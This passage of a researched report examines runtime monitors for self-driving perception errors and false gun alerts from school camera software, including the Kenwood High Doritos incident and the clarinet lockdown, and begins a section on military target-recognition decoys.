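A third design flags an image when several models give different answers, or when a camera's output conflicts with another sensor's. It can also check whether one model's answers are consistent with each other. Dario and colleagues cite a monitor that checks for boxes of an abnormal size or position, labels that change and objects that disappear. That monitor might well have flagged the changing labels in Tempe, or a face three times the normal size on a bus. A life-sized figure on a poster would be harder to detect because its size is plausible and its label stays the same. Several models trained on the same street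 images are also likely to label it a pedestrian.

Dario and colleagues call unfamiliarity "at best, a rough proxy" for errors, because a model can handle a new kind of image correctly and fail on a familiar kind. For example, a car may brake correctly the first time it encounters an elephant, but brake needlessly for an advert even after encountering many adverts.

### Familiar objects in the wrong place

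*Semantic Anomaly Detection with Large Language Models* (Elhafsi, Sinha and colleagues, 2023) uses the term *semantic anomaly* for an unusual combination of individually familiar things. Its examples include two well-known Tesla errors, one involving traffic lights carried on a truck and the other a stop sign on a billboard. In the first, the lights and the truck are each familiar, but working traffic lights aren't carried on trucks.

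The researchers built 69 scenarios in CARLA, a driving simulator, to test whether a language model could recognise such relations. Some had ordinary stop signs or traffic lights. Others had a stop sign on a billboard, a truck carrying traffic lights, or an object such as an elephant or a boat in the next lane. The car obeyed every stop sign and traffic light that its detector reported. The researchers say all the edge cases made it stop somewhere unsafe, such as in the middle of a junction or on a freeway.

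The object detector OWL-ViT listed the objects in view twice a second, with a short phrase about their setting, such as "near the road". A language model, OpenAI's text-davinci-003, received the list but not the image, and reasoned about whether anything listed could make the car behave unsafely. The researchers compared this monitor with SCOD, which estimates how uncertain the object detector is, and with the *Mahalanobis distance*, which measures how far a scene's features are from normal, adjusted for how much each feature usually varies.

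| Monitor | Billboard stop signs detected | Traffic lights on trucks detected | Strange objects detected | False alarms, as a share of checks with no anomaly in view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | 94% | 84% | 100% | 22% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 31% | 47% | 67% | 21% |
| SCOD | 13% | 63% | 7% | 7% |

The detection rates are inflated because the researchers counted an anomaly as detected if the monitor raised even one alarm while the anomaly was in view. A monitor that raised alarms at random on 22% of checks would detect about 92% of anomalies that stayed in view for five seconds. But the Mahalanobis monitor, scored by the same rule and with nearly the same false alarm rate, detected only 48% of the anomalies overall. The language model therefore seems to have detected something in these scenes that the feature distance missed.

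At two checks a second, a false alarm rate of 22% means about one false alarm every two seconds. In ordinary drives past traffic lights the rate was 46%, or almost one a second. Elhafsi and colleagues attribute most of the errors to the object detector, which described one real stop sign as an image on a billboard. When they gave the language model correct descriptions instead, it detected every anomaly and the false alarm rate fell to 8%.

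The language model flagged only 9% of the ordinary errors made by the car's own object detector, compared with 80% for SCOD, at similar false alarm rates of just over 40%. A language model given only a list of objects cannot detect a wrong item if the list still makes sense. The two monitors could therefore complement each other, but running both would also combine their false alarms.

### Comparing scene features with stored normal scenes

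In *Vision Foundation Model Embedding-Based Semantic Anomaly Detection* (2025), Ronecker, Foutter and colleagues tried to detect the same kinds of anomaly in CARLA without converting the image to text. They used DINOv2, a vision model trained on 142 million images, to divide each frame into 256 patches and describe each with 384 numbers. Their monitor compares these patches with stored patches from normal drives and marks those without a close match. Marking individual patches also shows where the anomaly is, which a single score for the whole scene can't do.

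A second version works with whole objects. The object detector OWLv2 finds them, another model outlines them, and the monitor averages the patch features inside each outline. In both versions, a filter can remove small isolated regions, which are often false alarms. To set the threshold, the researchers compared each stored image only with images from other drives. Consecutive frames are nearly identical, so including images from the same drive would have made normal scenes seem more familiar than they would be on a new drive.

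They also gave the images to GPT-4o, a vision-language model, and asked whether anything in them could cause unsafe driving. Each cell in the table gives the share of frames with an anomaly that the monitor flagged, followed by the share of normal frames it flagged. The results for the two feature-based versions include the filter.

| Scenario | GPT-4o | Whole objects | Patches |
|---|---|---|---|
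| Traffic lights on a truck | 30%, 6% | 54%, 17% | 37%, 38% |
| Stop sign on a billboard | 12%, 3% | 17%, 11% | 4%, 33% |
| Strange objects | 62%, 8% | 37%, 18% | 57%, 33% |
| All scenarios | 33%, 3% | 44%, 17% | 36%, 36% |

Overall, the patch version flagged normal frames as often as anomalous ones, so its alarms were no help in telling the two apart. With billboards it did worse than guessing. Ronecker and colleagues explain that billboards and traffic lights also appear in the normal drives, so their patches look familiar. In one scene with traffic lights on a truck, the patch version missed the lights and flagged only the truck, a Tesla Cybertruck, which was new to the monitor because the normal drives didn't include one.

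The version that used whole objects detected anomalies better, but it still missed five out of six frames with a billboard stop sign. These rates are for single frames, so they aren't comparable with the 94% in the earlier study. If frames were independent, a monitor with a 17% detection rate would flag at least one of ten billboard frames 84% of the time. With an 11% false alarm rate, it would also flag at least one of ten normal frames 69% of the time.

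GPT-4o sometimes identified what was in an image but missed the risk. It classified a stop sign on a billboard as normal because the sign provided "an important safety reminder". In another image, it flagged a truck carrying traffic lights, but only because the truck seemed misaligned. In a third, it described the truck as a parked vehicle and didn't mention the lights. The prompt may partly explain this, since its only example of an anomaly was a pedestrian with a bright green balloon, which gives little idea of what a car might misinterpret.

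The object detector caused other errors. It often detected the same streetlight or road sign several times, and the outlining model then split the object into fragments that looked unlike anything in the stored scenes. The researchers suggest that the simulator's artificial images may have contributed to both problems, since these models probably learned mostly from real photographs. The monitors might therefore do better on real roads, but real roads also have far more kinds of harmless but unfamiliar objects.

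### Real photographs and driving video

Later studies used real images. In *Can VLMs Unlock Semantic Anomaly Detection?*, Brusnicki, Pop and colleagues (2025) began with CODA, a collection of unusual road scenes, and took 100 photographs from it. Half of them contained an anomaly. They asked more than 30 vision-language models whether each scene was anomalous. GPT-4o found 60% of the anomalies, and 94% of its alarms were correct. GPT-5 found 77%, and 88% of its alarms were correct, but it took an average of 29 seconds per image. All the models date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may be faster and more accurate.

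The researchers then had models describe the road, the signs and signals, the moving objects and the weather separately before judging the scene. In a larger test, Gemini 2.0 Flash found 90% of the anomalies this way, up from 62%, but it needed five queries per image. The researchers also trained a much smaller model to judge an image in one step. It took 0.08 seconds per image and found 91% of the anomalies, and 97% of its alarms were correct.

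The test probably makes the smaller model look somewhat better than it is. Gemini drafted the labels for both the training and test images, and human reviewers corrected them, so the model may have learned some of Gemini's labelling habits. Half the test images contained anomalies, which is far more than a car would meet. The results imply that the model flagged about 3% of normal images. If one image in 1,000 contained an anomaly, the model would raise about 35 false alarms for every correct one. The anomalies also included weather and road conditions, so the score doesn't show how often the model would detect a stop sign on a billboard.

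*A Semantic Observer Layer for Autonomous Vehicles* (Runwal, Gajare and colleagues, 2026) tested a monitor on video clips for learner drivers practising the British hazard perception test. The monitor used Nvidia's vision-language model Cosmos-Reason1-7B, which processed five frames covering five seconds and labelled them "Anomaly" or "Normal" in about half a second. It detected 51 of 66 hazards (77%) but raised false alarms on 84 of 180 normal samples, so only 38% of its alarms were correct.

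Runwal and colleagues wanted the monitor to detect at least 90% of hazards and wanted at least 80% of its alarms to be correct. They say it met the second target, but the 82.8% they cite comes from a test on still photographs. Damaged roads appeared in 79% of those photographs, so a monitor that flagged every one would have scored 79%. On video, the monitor missed both targets, and they conclude that a car must not rely on it as its only safety layer.

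Compressing the model caused a more serious problem. A version stored at four bits per number worked about as well as an eight-bit version on photographs, but on video it detected only 7 of the 66 hazards. A developer who tested it only on photographs would have missed this. The clips were scripted and showed ordinary hazards, so this study doesn't measure how well the monitor handles pictures of people or signs either.

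### Judging what the car does

Even a perfect detector of unusual scenes would raise alarms when a car was driving correctly. When a stop sign appears on a billboard, for example, the car should keep going. *Action-Conditioned VLM Monitoring for Autonomous Vehicle Semantic Anomalies* (Adejumo, Ankalkope and colleagues, 2026) therefore describes a monitor that compares the car's action with what the scene requires. A vision-language model takes a short video that ends before the car responds and outputs whether the car should continue, slow, stop or wait. The monitor raises an alarm if the car's movement doesn't match that output. It would flag a car that stopped for the billboard, or one that drove over a fire hose lying across the road.

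The researchers tested the monitor on 235 AI-generated videos of 15 types of scenario, including murals, traffic lights carried as cargo, and signs on billboards and clothing. The monitor judged 83% of the videos correctly, compared with 74.5% for the same model when it judged the whole video in one step. It detected 77% of the wrong actions, compared with 54% for the one-step method, but its false alarm rate was higher, at 12% compared with 7%.

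In a variant where people had marked the moment of decision in each video, the monitor detected 65 of 70 needless reactions but only 19 of 40 failures to respond to a real hazard. Murals caused half of this variant's errors. It classified 10 of 31 mural videos correctly, compared with 19 for the one-step method. Comparing actions can't help if the model misinterprets the painting and so gets the expected action wrong.

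These results may not carry over to new scenes. The prompt told the model to distinguish real hazards from depictions, and the researchers chose its wording after trying more than 30 versions on the same videos. When they trained a model on this task, it scored 94% on new variations of familiar scenarios but about 73% on unfamiliar kinds of scenario, which a monitor for unforeseen situations needs to handle well.

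*Drive the Thoughts* (2026) describes a related monitor for driving models that write out their reasoning. The monitor checks whether the car's planned path matches that reasoning. False alarms were common, and some unsafe paths matched the reasoning. If a model mistook a poster for a person, wrote "pedestrian ahead" and braked, the monitor would miss the error because the braking matched the reasoning.

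### Delay and shared errors

A warning is useful only if it arrives while the car can still respond. The table shows how far a car would travel during each check at 77 km/h, the speed of the Li Auto before it braked for the billboard. The researchers ran the checks on different computers, so the times are only roughly comparable.

| Check | Average or typical time | Distance travelled |
|---|---|---|
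| Object detection and comparison with stored scenes (Sinha and colleagues) | 0.05 seconds | 1 metre |
| Small trained model (Brusnicki and colleagues) | 0.08 seconds | 2 metres |
| Compact model on video (Runwal and colleagues) | 0.5 seconds | 10 metres |
| GPT-4 with step-by-step reasoning (Sinha and colleagues) | 19 seconds | 400 metres |
| Two-stage check of the car's action (Adejumo and colleagues) | 47 seconds | 1,000 metres |

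The last two are far too slow to prevent a needless stop, though developers could still use them to search recorded drives for mistakes. Faster computers and smaller models will shorten the delays, but speeding up a model can make it less accurate, as happened with the compressed video model.

A monitor also adds little protection if it makes the same mistakes as the main model. Suppose a detector misses 1% of obstacles. A monitor that catches 90% of those misses reduces the miss rate to 0.1%. If both use the same camera and similar training images, the monitor may catch only 40% of the misses, which leaves a rate of 0.6%. A monitor that uses a different kind of sensor, such as lidar, usually shares fewer of the detector's errors.

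Written words in a scene can also mislead checks that rely on vision-language models, as earlier tests with false labels on objects showed.

### What to do after a warning

An anomaly warning alone isn't enough for a car to decide whether to brake. The car should drive past a billboard that shows a stop sign but stop for a wall painted to look like a road. If the car's only response to a warning is an emergency stop, a monitor that correctly detects the billboard will cause the same needless stop as a detector that mistakes it for a real sign. Runwal and colleagues classify a needless switch to the backup system as a hazard, though a less serious one than a missed danger. They propose waiting for several alarms in a row, which slows the response.

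Ships often have more time to respond. *Foundation models on the bridge* (2025) describes a monitor for an autonomous vessel. When the monitor detects an unfamiliar scene, it responds with a fallback manoeuvre intended to keep the vessel safe until a human takes control. In a small test with artificially edited images, it detected every hazard and wrongly flagged about 4% of normal scenes.

Sinha and colleagues designed a system for a delivery drone that has to act while a language model is still working. The drone quickly compares what it sees with stored scenes and raises an alarm if something looks unusual. The language model then decides whether the unusual object is dangerous and, if so, where the drone should land. Meanwhile, the planning software calculates a path to each possible landing area and requires all the paths to begin with the same movements. The paths separate only after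 the longest time the language model should need, so the drone can still reach every landing area when the decision arrives. This makes the drone slow down. If the object turns out to be harmless, the drone continues its delivery.

In 500 simulated scenarios, the drone always reached the landing area that the language model chose. A planner that ignored the model's response delay succeeded in 23%, and one that started planning only after the danger was confirmed succeeded in 15%. The drone's result depends on the language model answering within 1.5 seconds, but in the same team's hardware tests, GPT-4 took 19 seconds on average when it reasoned step by step. The success rate doesn't measure whether the model chose the right landing area. In a separate test using written descriptions of unusual flying scenes, GPT-4 called for a fallback in 89% of the dangerous cases and 10% of the harmless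 ones.

A car can slow gently while it gathers more evidence. If it starts at 77 km/h and slows by 1.5 metres per second each second, it will be going about 61 km/h after three seconds, and its hard-stop distance will have fallen from 29 metres to 18. If the driver behind reacts after 1.5 seconds and brakes at the same rate as the car in front, the gap between them shrinks by about 7 metres, compared with 32 metres if both cars stop hard. A driver following one second behind would then still have a gap of about 14 metres, whereas the hard stop would cause a collision.

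Even this mild response requires a much lower false alarm rate than most of these monitors have achieved. If a car slowed for three seconds after each alarm from the language-model monitor that Elhafsi and colleagues tested in CARLA, it would usually get another false alarm before it could speed up again.

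## False alerts, human review and police response

Companies such as Omnilert and ZeroEyes sell software that searches the video from a school's existing cameras for visible guns. People check an alert before the police act on it, unlike with Ningbo's street screen, which apparently displayed the face automatically. Schools need these reviewers because a gun in a school is among the rarest things that cameras look for, so almost all the alerts can be false even when the software rarely makes a mistake.

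### Why most gun alerts are false

The *base rate* is how often the target occurs among everything a system examines. If r is the base rate, d the share of real guns that the software detects and f the share of harmless objects that set off an alert, then

share of alerts that are true = r × d / [r × d + (1 − r) × f]

In a hypothetical example, a school district's cameras examine one million objects a day, and the software raises one false alert for every 100,000 of them. One visible gun appears each year, and the software has a 90% chance of detecting it. The district gets about 3,650 false alerts a year and, on average, 0.9 true ones, so about one alert in 4,000 is true.

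The district needs to know how likely an alert is to be false. That depends on both the software's error rate and how many harmless objects the cameras see for each gun. A false alert for one harmless object in 100,000 therefore does not mean that 99.999% of alerts are correct.

Human review removes many false alerts, but those that remain may still outnumber the true ones. The table is based on the assumption that reviewers never dismiss a real gun.

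| Stage | False alerts per year | True alerts per year | Share that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software alone | 3,650 | 0.9 | 0.02% |
| After a reviewer who dismisses 99% of false alerts | about 36 | 0.9 | 2.4% |
| After a second reviewer who dismisses 80% of the rest | about 7 | 0.9 | 11% |

The second reviewer does worse because the first has already removed the easy cases, leaving only images that looked enough like a gun to get past the first reviewer. With only the first reviewer, the software would have to make about one-fortieth as many false alerts for half the alerts that reached the police to be true. A higher threshold could reduce false alerts, but the software would probably also miss more real guns.

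### The alert at Kenwood High School

Baltimore County, Maryland, began using Omnilert in its schools in 2023. Matthews (2026), in *What is Omnilalert?*, describes two human checks. Omnilert's monitoring staff look at any alert above a set threshold, then pass it to school security staff, who decide whether to involve the police. According to Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025), the district's safety staff validate or cancel each alert and notify the police only if they validate it. Other administrators and staff receive the alerts and cancellations, but only "for awareness purposes".

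On 20 October 2025, 16-year-old Taki Allen was waiting with three friends outside Kenwood High School for a ride home from football practice. He had been eating a bag of Doritos. The timeline below combines the district's account with details from a lawsuit the four students filed in November 2026, as reported in International Business Times UK's *AI Flags Bag of Doritos as Gun, Sending Armed Police*. No court has ruled on the students' allegations.

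| Time | Event | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Shortly before 7:04 pm | The software flags what Allen is holding, with a confidence score of 90% | Alleged |
| Within seconds | Omnilert's staff approve the image and forward it | Omnilert's account |
| 7:04 pm | The alert goes out for review | District |
| 7:05 to 7:06 pm | Two district safety officials and a police official review the alert and cancel it | District |
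| 7:17 pm | The principal reports the alert to the police officer assigned to the school, who calls the local precinct | District |
| 7:21 pm | The police send officers | Alleged |
| 7:23 pm | The first officer arrives, responding to a report of a suspicious person with a weapon | District |

The students say that at least six police cars arrived, and that officers, many with guns drawn, ordered all four of them to their knees, handcuffed them and searched them. WMAR-2 News' *Students sue Baltimore County schools, police after AI system mistook chips* reports that body camera footage shows the handcuffing and searches. The police found no gun. In *School's AI Surveillance System Flagged Student's Bag of Doritos as a Gun*, Simpson (2026) quotes one officer's parting remark from the lawsuit: "Hey, thanks for not running away, that would have been a real problem."

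Press accounts disagree about the order of events. CBS News' *Baltimore County students sue over AI system that mistook Doritos bag* mentions the cancellation after the search, as if the search had led to it. The district, Omnilert and the students all say it came within about two minutes of the alert, and they have little reason to agree on a false detail. Simpson writes that the cancellation came more than 10 minutes before the police arrived, but by the district's timeline it was at least 17 minutes. The CBS article also says that officers searched only one of the four students, while the students say that officers searched all of them.

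### Whether the bag looked like a gun

Omnilert blamed the lighting, the colouring of the bag and the way Allen was holding it. In The Baltimore Banner's *Baltimore County school gun detection system mistook a bag of chips*, a spokesman said most people would still think the image showed a gun, but the company's privacy policy prevented him from sharing it. Police showed Allen the image, and he said it looked like a bag of chips.

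The Baltimore Banner reports that Maryland's Office of the Inspector General for Education investigated and gave a different explanation. It found that the software had reacted to the position and angle of Allen's hand, not to the bag. He was holding something near his hip that stuck out slightly beyond his fingers. The two explanations can be reconciled. A hand at the hip with the end of an object showing looks roughly like a hand holding a pistol, and a detector trained on pictures of people holding guns can learn the hand along with the gun. The bag still mattered because nothing would have stuck out of an empty hand.

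The reviewers' decisions suggest that the still image was misleading and the video much less so. Omnilert's staff approved the alert after reviewing an image. The company then sent the district the image and a short video, and the three officials who cancelled the alert recognised a bag of crisps, according to the lawsuit. A few seconds of video might have shown Allen eating. As with a face cropped from the side of a bus, a reviewer who sees only part of the scene may lack the evidence needed to correct the software.

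The inspector general also looked into complaints that the software targets students of colour, and found no bias on the grounds that the software considers objects and not a person's race. This reasoning is weak, because a detector that receives no information about race can still make more mistakes with dark hands if its training images included few of them, or if a dark object stands out less against dark skin. To find out, someone would have to compare false alert rates for students of different races, and press accounts of the report don't mention such a comparison. Allen's grandfather believes that race played a part and questioned whether the principal would have contacted the police about white students, which testing the software can't show.

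### How a cancelled alert still brought the police

The principal saw the alert in a text message, followed the link to the video and paused it to enlarge the picture. The inspector general found that someone zooming in on a phone screen could overlook the text that cancelled the alert. The principal told investigators that she had also tried to reach the district's safety staff, and had noticed the cancellation only after police told her they had cleared the school grounds.

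The students' lawyer, Lon Engel, describes this differently. He told WMAR-2 News that the principal "overrides the cancellation", which implies that she knew about it. International Business Times UK, describing the complaint, says only that she didn't acknowledge the cancellation notice, so she may not have seen it. The lawsuit also cites text messages in which she and the school's police officer allegedly laughed about the bag of chips afterwards. The messages may affect how a court views her conduct, but they don't show what she knew at 7:17.

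UA.News' *US students sue over AI weapon alert triggered by chips*, which summarises an Ars Technica article, reports that the principal's message said the object "might not" be a weapon. If so, that doubt was lost before officers responded to a report of a suspicious person with a weapon. A school's police officer who phones a precinct may well leave out a qualification that would have changed how the officers approached.

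Omnilert says everyone who received the original alert also received the cancellation, and the inspector general counted 15 recipients, five from the school system and ten from the police. But the principal passed the alert on by message, and the school's officer then called the precinct, so the officers in the cars depended on other people to relay both the alert and the cancellation. The students say the responding officers hadn't seen the cancellation, and that they had the picture of Allen but didn't examine it before drawing their guns.

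Sending every alert to many people makes this kind of failure more likely. Engel says that Omnilert produces 12 false positives a day in the county. If that is right and each goes to 15 people, there are about 66,000 chances a year for someone to miss a cancellation. If just one in 100,000 of these led to a call to the police, the county would have one such call about every 18 months.

The inspector general recommended that the district review how many people receive alerts. The inspector general also recommended replacing text messages with Omnilert's app, so that everyone sees alerts in the same format, and training school executives and police twice a year. The inspector general's report also warned that the district loses control over alert notifications once the police are involved, according to WMAR-2 News' *State officials say AI system didn't discriminate based on color*.

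A simpler change would be to notify administrators only after the safety staff have validated the alert. They would lose a minute or two if the gun were real, but would never have to notice a cancellation. Alternatively, the link in the original text could open a page with the word "cancelled" across the picture, and police dispatchers could check an alert's status before sending anyone. Somebody could also have looked at the live picture from the same camera at 7:21.

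The district said at first that the principal had followed protocol by alerting the school's officer, then clarified that administrators should work directly with the central security office. If the district's spokesperson was unsure of the procedure that week, the principal could easily have been unsure too. Investigators heard that administrators had trained in person before the system went live, but the district supplied no attendance logs to confirm it. The district accepted the recommendations and retrained administrators and police in November 2025.

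Officials defended the software. The superintendent told CBS News' *A.I. gun detection false alarm at school* that it "did what it was supposed to do" by sending an alert for people to check. The police said their officers responded appropriately to the information they had. Each statement may be true of the step it describes, but together the steps sent armed officers to confront four unarmed teenagers over an object that three officials had already identified.

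The lawsuit, filed on 17 November 2026, names Omnilert, the county, its board of education and individual school and police officials. *Students sue Baltimore County schools after AI weapons detection mistook chips* (Griffith, 2026) quotes the complaint's charge that the schools had no protocols to protect students against false alerts. The students want damages and a court order. According to *Omnilert*, a page by the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law, one of the organisations representing them, the order would stop the county from using Omnilert or similar systems until it has adequate procedures for checking alerts, communicating cancellations and training staff, but it wouldn't require a more accurate detector.

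The school system and police declined to comment on the lawsuit. Omnilert said it was truly sorry for the students' fear and that "a canceled alert must stay canceled".

### The clarinet in Florida

In December 2025, Lawton Chiles Middle School in Oviedo, Florida, went into lockdown because the company ZeroEyes had reported a student's clarinet as a gun. Jacobs, in *A Florida school went into lockdown after AI flagged a clarinet*, explains that analysts at the company's monitoring centre confirm each alert before they notify a school or the police, and they had confirmed this one.

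In Oviedo, the reviewers agreed with the software, so there was no correction to pass on to officers. Omnilert's staff also approved the false alert at Kenwood. Baltimore County had a second set of reviewers, who had a video and didn't work for Omnilert. They cancelled the alert within two minutes, but the cancellation didn't reach the officers.

The image in the clarinet case may have been hard for the analysts to judge. The principal's message asked parents to talk to their children about the dangers of pretending to have a weapon at school, which suggests that the student was holding the clarinet like a rifle. A long dark tube at someone's shoulder looks much more like a gun than a crumpled bag does. An analyst could reasonably have been unsure, but may not have had a way to report that. If analysts can only confirm or dismiss an alert, confirming a possible rifle causes the same lockdown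 as confirming an obvious one.

ZeroEyes trained its software on images of more than 100 types of firearm. Adding more types might not stop the software from mistaking harmless objects for guns, because it also needs examples labelled as harmless, such as instruments, umbrellas and tools held like guns.

### Why people go along with an alert

Psychologists call the tendency to rely too much on a machine's advice *automation bias*. In *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick gave volunteers a simulated flight task and gave some of them an automated aid that was usually right. People with the aid missed events that it failed to announce. They also followed its wrong advice when other, completely reliable instruments contradicted it.

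In their review *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) found that people check automation less carefully when other tasks compete for their attention. Both experts and novices do this. They also concluded that training and instructions don't prevent automation bias, which is discouraging for a school district whose main remedy is more training. Changing who receives alerts or what the screen displays depends less on people staying vigilant.

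An alert also influences what the reviewer looks for. Someone who sees a picture of a teenager holding something might think of a phone or a snack, but a reviewer who opens the same picture labeled as a gun alert will look for a gun. Reviewers also know that forwarding a false alert about a clarinet will frighten people for a morning. Dismissing a real rifle is a worse mistake, and they may have to explain it after a shooting.

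People are also more likely to miss a target when targets are rare. *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005) describes an experiment in which volunteers looked for tools in cluttered images. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. A reviewer who has dismissed thousands of phones and umbrellas might therefore dismiss the first real gun. In the earlier example, a 30% miss rate would reduce the true alerts that reach the police from 0.9 a year to about 0.6.

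It isn't obvious which tendency is stronger in a gun-monitoring centre, because the laboratory tasks involved no armed response and no possibility of a massacre. Airports test their security staff by inserting artificial images of weapons among the X-rays of real bags and counting how many the staff catch. A monitoring company could do the same with images of guns and look-alikes, provided that a test image confirmed by an analyst could never reach a school. The results would show how often its analysts miss guns and how often they forward look-alikes, such as clarinets.

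The principal at Kenwood watched the video and tried to reach the safety staff before the police told her they had cleared the grounds, so her actions don't fit the simplest picture of automation bias. The officers also had doubts, though a little late. One allegedly told the students that "AI is not the best", and WMAR-2 News' *Body cam footage shows officers second guessing AI alert* reports similar remarks in the police footage. Officers who hear that someone has a weapon can't safely assume that the report is wrong, however often such reports have been wrong before, so alerts should be questioned before they lead to a police call.

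### What is known about error rates

Neither Omnilert nor ZeroEyes appears to have published the figures a buyer would need to use the formula. Jacobs reports that ZeroEyes has released little data on accuracy, false positives or confirmed threats, and that few independent evaluations exist. Seminole County's schools, which include Lawton Chiles, pay $250,000 for the service and call it an effective deterrent, but did not say how many real threats it has detected. A deterrent effect would be hard to find in the alerts, because cameras can't detect a gun that someone decided not to bring.

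According to the inspector general's report, Baltimore County's staff have received thousands of alerts since 2023, and fewer than 1% required them to notify the police. The students' side counts the rest as false positives. WSVN's *Maryland high students filed lawsuit after chips bag triggered armed police response* attributes to the report a finding that more than 99% of alerts were false positives, and The New Republic's *Cops Detained Teens at Gunpoint After AI Misidentified Bag of Chips* also gives 99%.

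The two measures differ slightly. A camera that correctly detects the pistol on a police officer's belt produces a true alert that doesn't require a call to the police. If staff mistake a toy for a gun and call the police, the false alert counts among the 1%. Still, the figure makes it very unlikely that more than a small fraction of the alerts were about dangerous weapons, as expected for any detector with a rare target.

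Engel's figure of 12 false positives a day would amount to about 4,400 a year if it applied every day. He represents the plaintiffs and didn't give a basis for the figure, but it is consistent with thousands of alerts since 2023. With more than 7,000 cameras, each would produce a false alert roughly every 19 months. That is a low rate per camera, but the county would still have a false alert every two hours on average.

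Omnilert has claimed that its product distinguishes guns from phones, hand tools and common office objects, according to The New Republic. The product could correctly identify most phones and still make 12 mistakes a day.

Even less is known about missed guns. In January 2025, a student opened fire in the cafeteria of Antioch High School in Nashville, killing another student and then himself. The school's Omnilert software didn't detect the gun. The company's chief executive said the gun wasn't visible to the cameras, so the software hadn't failed to recognise it. Futurism's *Company Behind AI School Surveillance System in Major Trouble* reports that a survivor later sued Omnilert, alleging that it knew or should have known about serious limits on what the system could detect.

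If the company is right, the detection rate for visible guns is a poor measure of protection from shootings. Suppose software detects 90% of guns that are clearly visible on camera, but only 30% of attackers show their gun to a camera before they fire. The software would then give an early warning in 27% of attacks. A walk-through metal detector doesn't need the gun to be visible, though it has false alarms and causes queues.

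Public records could fill some of these gaps. The Maryland Center for School Safety is conducting a two-year study of weapon detection in the state's middle and high schools, but the published results will leave out specific information about individual schools and school systems, according to its interim report, MCSS (2025). There may be good security reasons for this, since a list of each school's detectors would help an attacker. But a statewide total of alerts, police calls and guns found would give buyers a lot of useful information while revealing very little to attackers.

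In Lawrence, Kansas, a product called Gaggle that monitors students' writing flagged more than 1,200 incidents in ten months. School officials judged almost two-thirds of them to be non-issues, including over 200 false alarms from homework. Fortune (2025) reports that the Associated Press obtained the figures through a public records request, because companies keep their false alarm rates private. A false alert share of two-thirds is far better than 99%, but the difference mostly reflects the base rate, since students write worrying things much more often than they carry guns in view of a camera.

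The Federal Trade Commission, a US consumer protection agency, alleged that Evolv had deceptively advertised that its walk-through scanners would detect all weapons. A student with a knife had got past one at a New York school and stabbed another child. Evolv settled without admitting wrongdoing, and the order bans it from making the claims that the agency challenged, according to CBS News' *AI security company made false claims about weapons-detection system*. The scanners use different technology from vision systems, but it is reasonable to ask for the same evidence when a company claims its system can tell guns from phones.

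### Whether early warning justifies the false alerts

Omnilert argues that its system should send anything that could be a firearm to trained people, because missing a real gun is the worst possible outcome. The company also says detecting a gun before anyone fires gives a school more time to respond. This is a reasonable argument for a sensitive detector. If three officials spend two minutes on each of 12 false alerts a day, the county loses a little over an hour of staff time. Few people would object if this gave even a modest chance of an earlier warning.

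The argument doesn't justify passing doubtful alerts to the police. Responses can be weighed the same way as emergency braking: if a missed gunman is 10,000 times as bad as a needless police response, responding makes sense whenever the chance of a real threat is above 0.01%. In the invented example, 0.02% of alerts are true, so every alert passes that test before anyone looks at it. A district that applied the rule literally would send armed officers 3,650 times a year. Checking the video first makes more sense, because it takes only two minutes and removes most of the false alerts.

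False alerts that reach the police are also dangerous. Suppose, with invented numbers again, that one armed response in 10,000 ends with police killing a student. At 36 false responses a year, that is about 0.004 deaths a year. Suppose also that one visible gun in 100 belongs to someone about to start shooting, and that an early alert saves one life in a tenth of those cases. With 0.9 detections a year, the system saves about 0.001 lives a year, so it does more harm than good. If the alert saves a life in half of those cases, the system saves 0.0045 lives a year, slightly more than the number lost to false responses.

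These results are too sensitive to the assumptions to settle whether a school should buy the software, but they do show which numbers matter. With the lower estimate of lives saved, halving the false alerts that reach the police would prevent about 0.0018 deaths a year, while doubling the lives saved per alert would prevent about 0.0009. A district also has much more control over false alerts than over the lives saved per alert. The example leaves out injuries, trauma and the cost of lockdowns. Allen is in therapy, according to The Baltimore Banner, and avoids the benches where the police stopped him.

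David Riedman, who maintains a database of American school shootings, doubts that early alerts are worth much. He said he had never seen a school shooting "where there was a lack of notification", and that the money could have paid for a counsellor. His first point is open to dispute, because people usually call the police after the first shot and the software is supposed to raise an alert before it. But an early alert only helps if it leaves enough time to lock a door or stop the attacker. At Kenwood, the first officer arrived 19 minutes after the alert. The police would presumably have come sooner if the safety staff had validated it, but the review alone took a minute or two, and an attacker who draws a gun in a corridor may fire within seconds.

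Baltimore County's contract is worth $2.6 million over three years, or about $870,000 a year, according to The Baltimore Banner, while Matthews cites the inspector general for an annual allocation of $560,000. Across the county's 165 schools, that is roughly $3,400 to $5,300 per school each year. This is much less than a counsellor's salary, but the annual total would pay for several counsellors across the county.

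A gentler police response would reduce the harm without making the detector less sensitive. When a report rests only on a camera alert, the dispatcher could tell the officers so, send them the video and ask someone at the school to look. Responding gradually while gathering more evidence would lose time if the threat were real. In November 2025, Omnilert reported a possible gun at Parkville High School, in the same district. A police supervisor requested a search as a precaution, and staff moved the students to a supervised safe area, according to a Patch report in the AI Incident Database. The police found no threat. The response still disrupted a Friday evening at the school, but the report doesn't mention officers pointing guns at anyone.

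## Military target recognition, decoys and disguise

Nobody meant Taki Allen's bag of crisps to look like a gun, but in war people disguise things on purpose, and they now try to mislead software as well as people. *Automatic target recognition* searches images from a drone, satellite or missile for objects such as aircraft, trucks and people. It may only mark them on an operator's screen, or it may steer a weapon towards them.

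A detector's good average result can be almost meaningless when an opponent controls what the camera films. Suppose a detector misses 3% of trucks in each of nine paint schemes and 80% in a tenth. If all ten are equally common, it misses 10.7% of trucks overall. An army that discovers the weak scheme can paint every truck that way, which raises the miss rate to 80%.

Developers also have less training data. A carmaker can film millions of pedestrians, but an air force may have only a few pictures of an enemy's newest missile launcher, perhaps all from similar angles. Results are harder to check because a drone that explodes on a painted aeroplane destroys its own camera, the side that painted it has no reason to admit what the drone hit, and the attackers may keep their footage secret. Either kind of error can kill, since a weapon may strike a civilian vehicle after a false positive and a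 launcher may survive to fire after a false negative.

### Painted aircraft and tyres on bombers

In April 2024, Britain's Ministry of Defence released images of fighter aircraft painted on the concrete at Kirovskoe airfield in occupied Crimea, Forces News reports. The ministry said similar scenes had appeared at at least 12 other Russian airbases, according to Ukrinform's *Russia applying decoy to save warplanes from Ukrainian strikes*.

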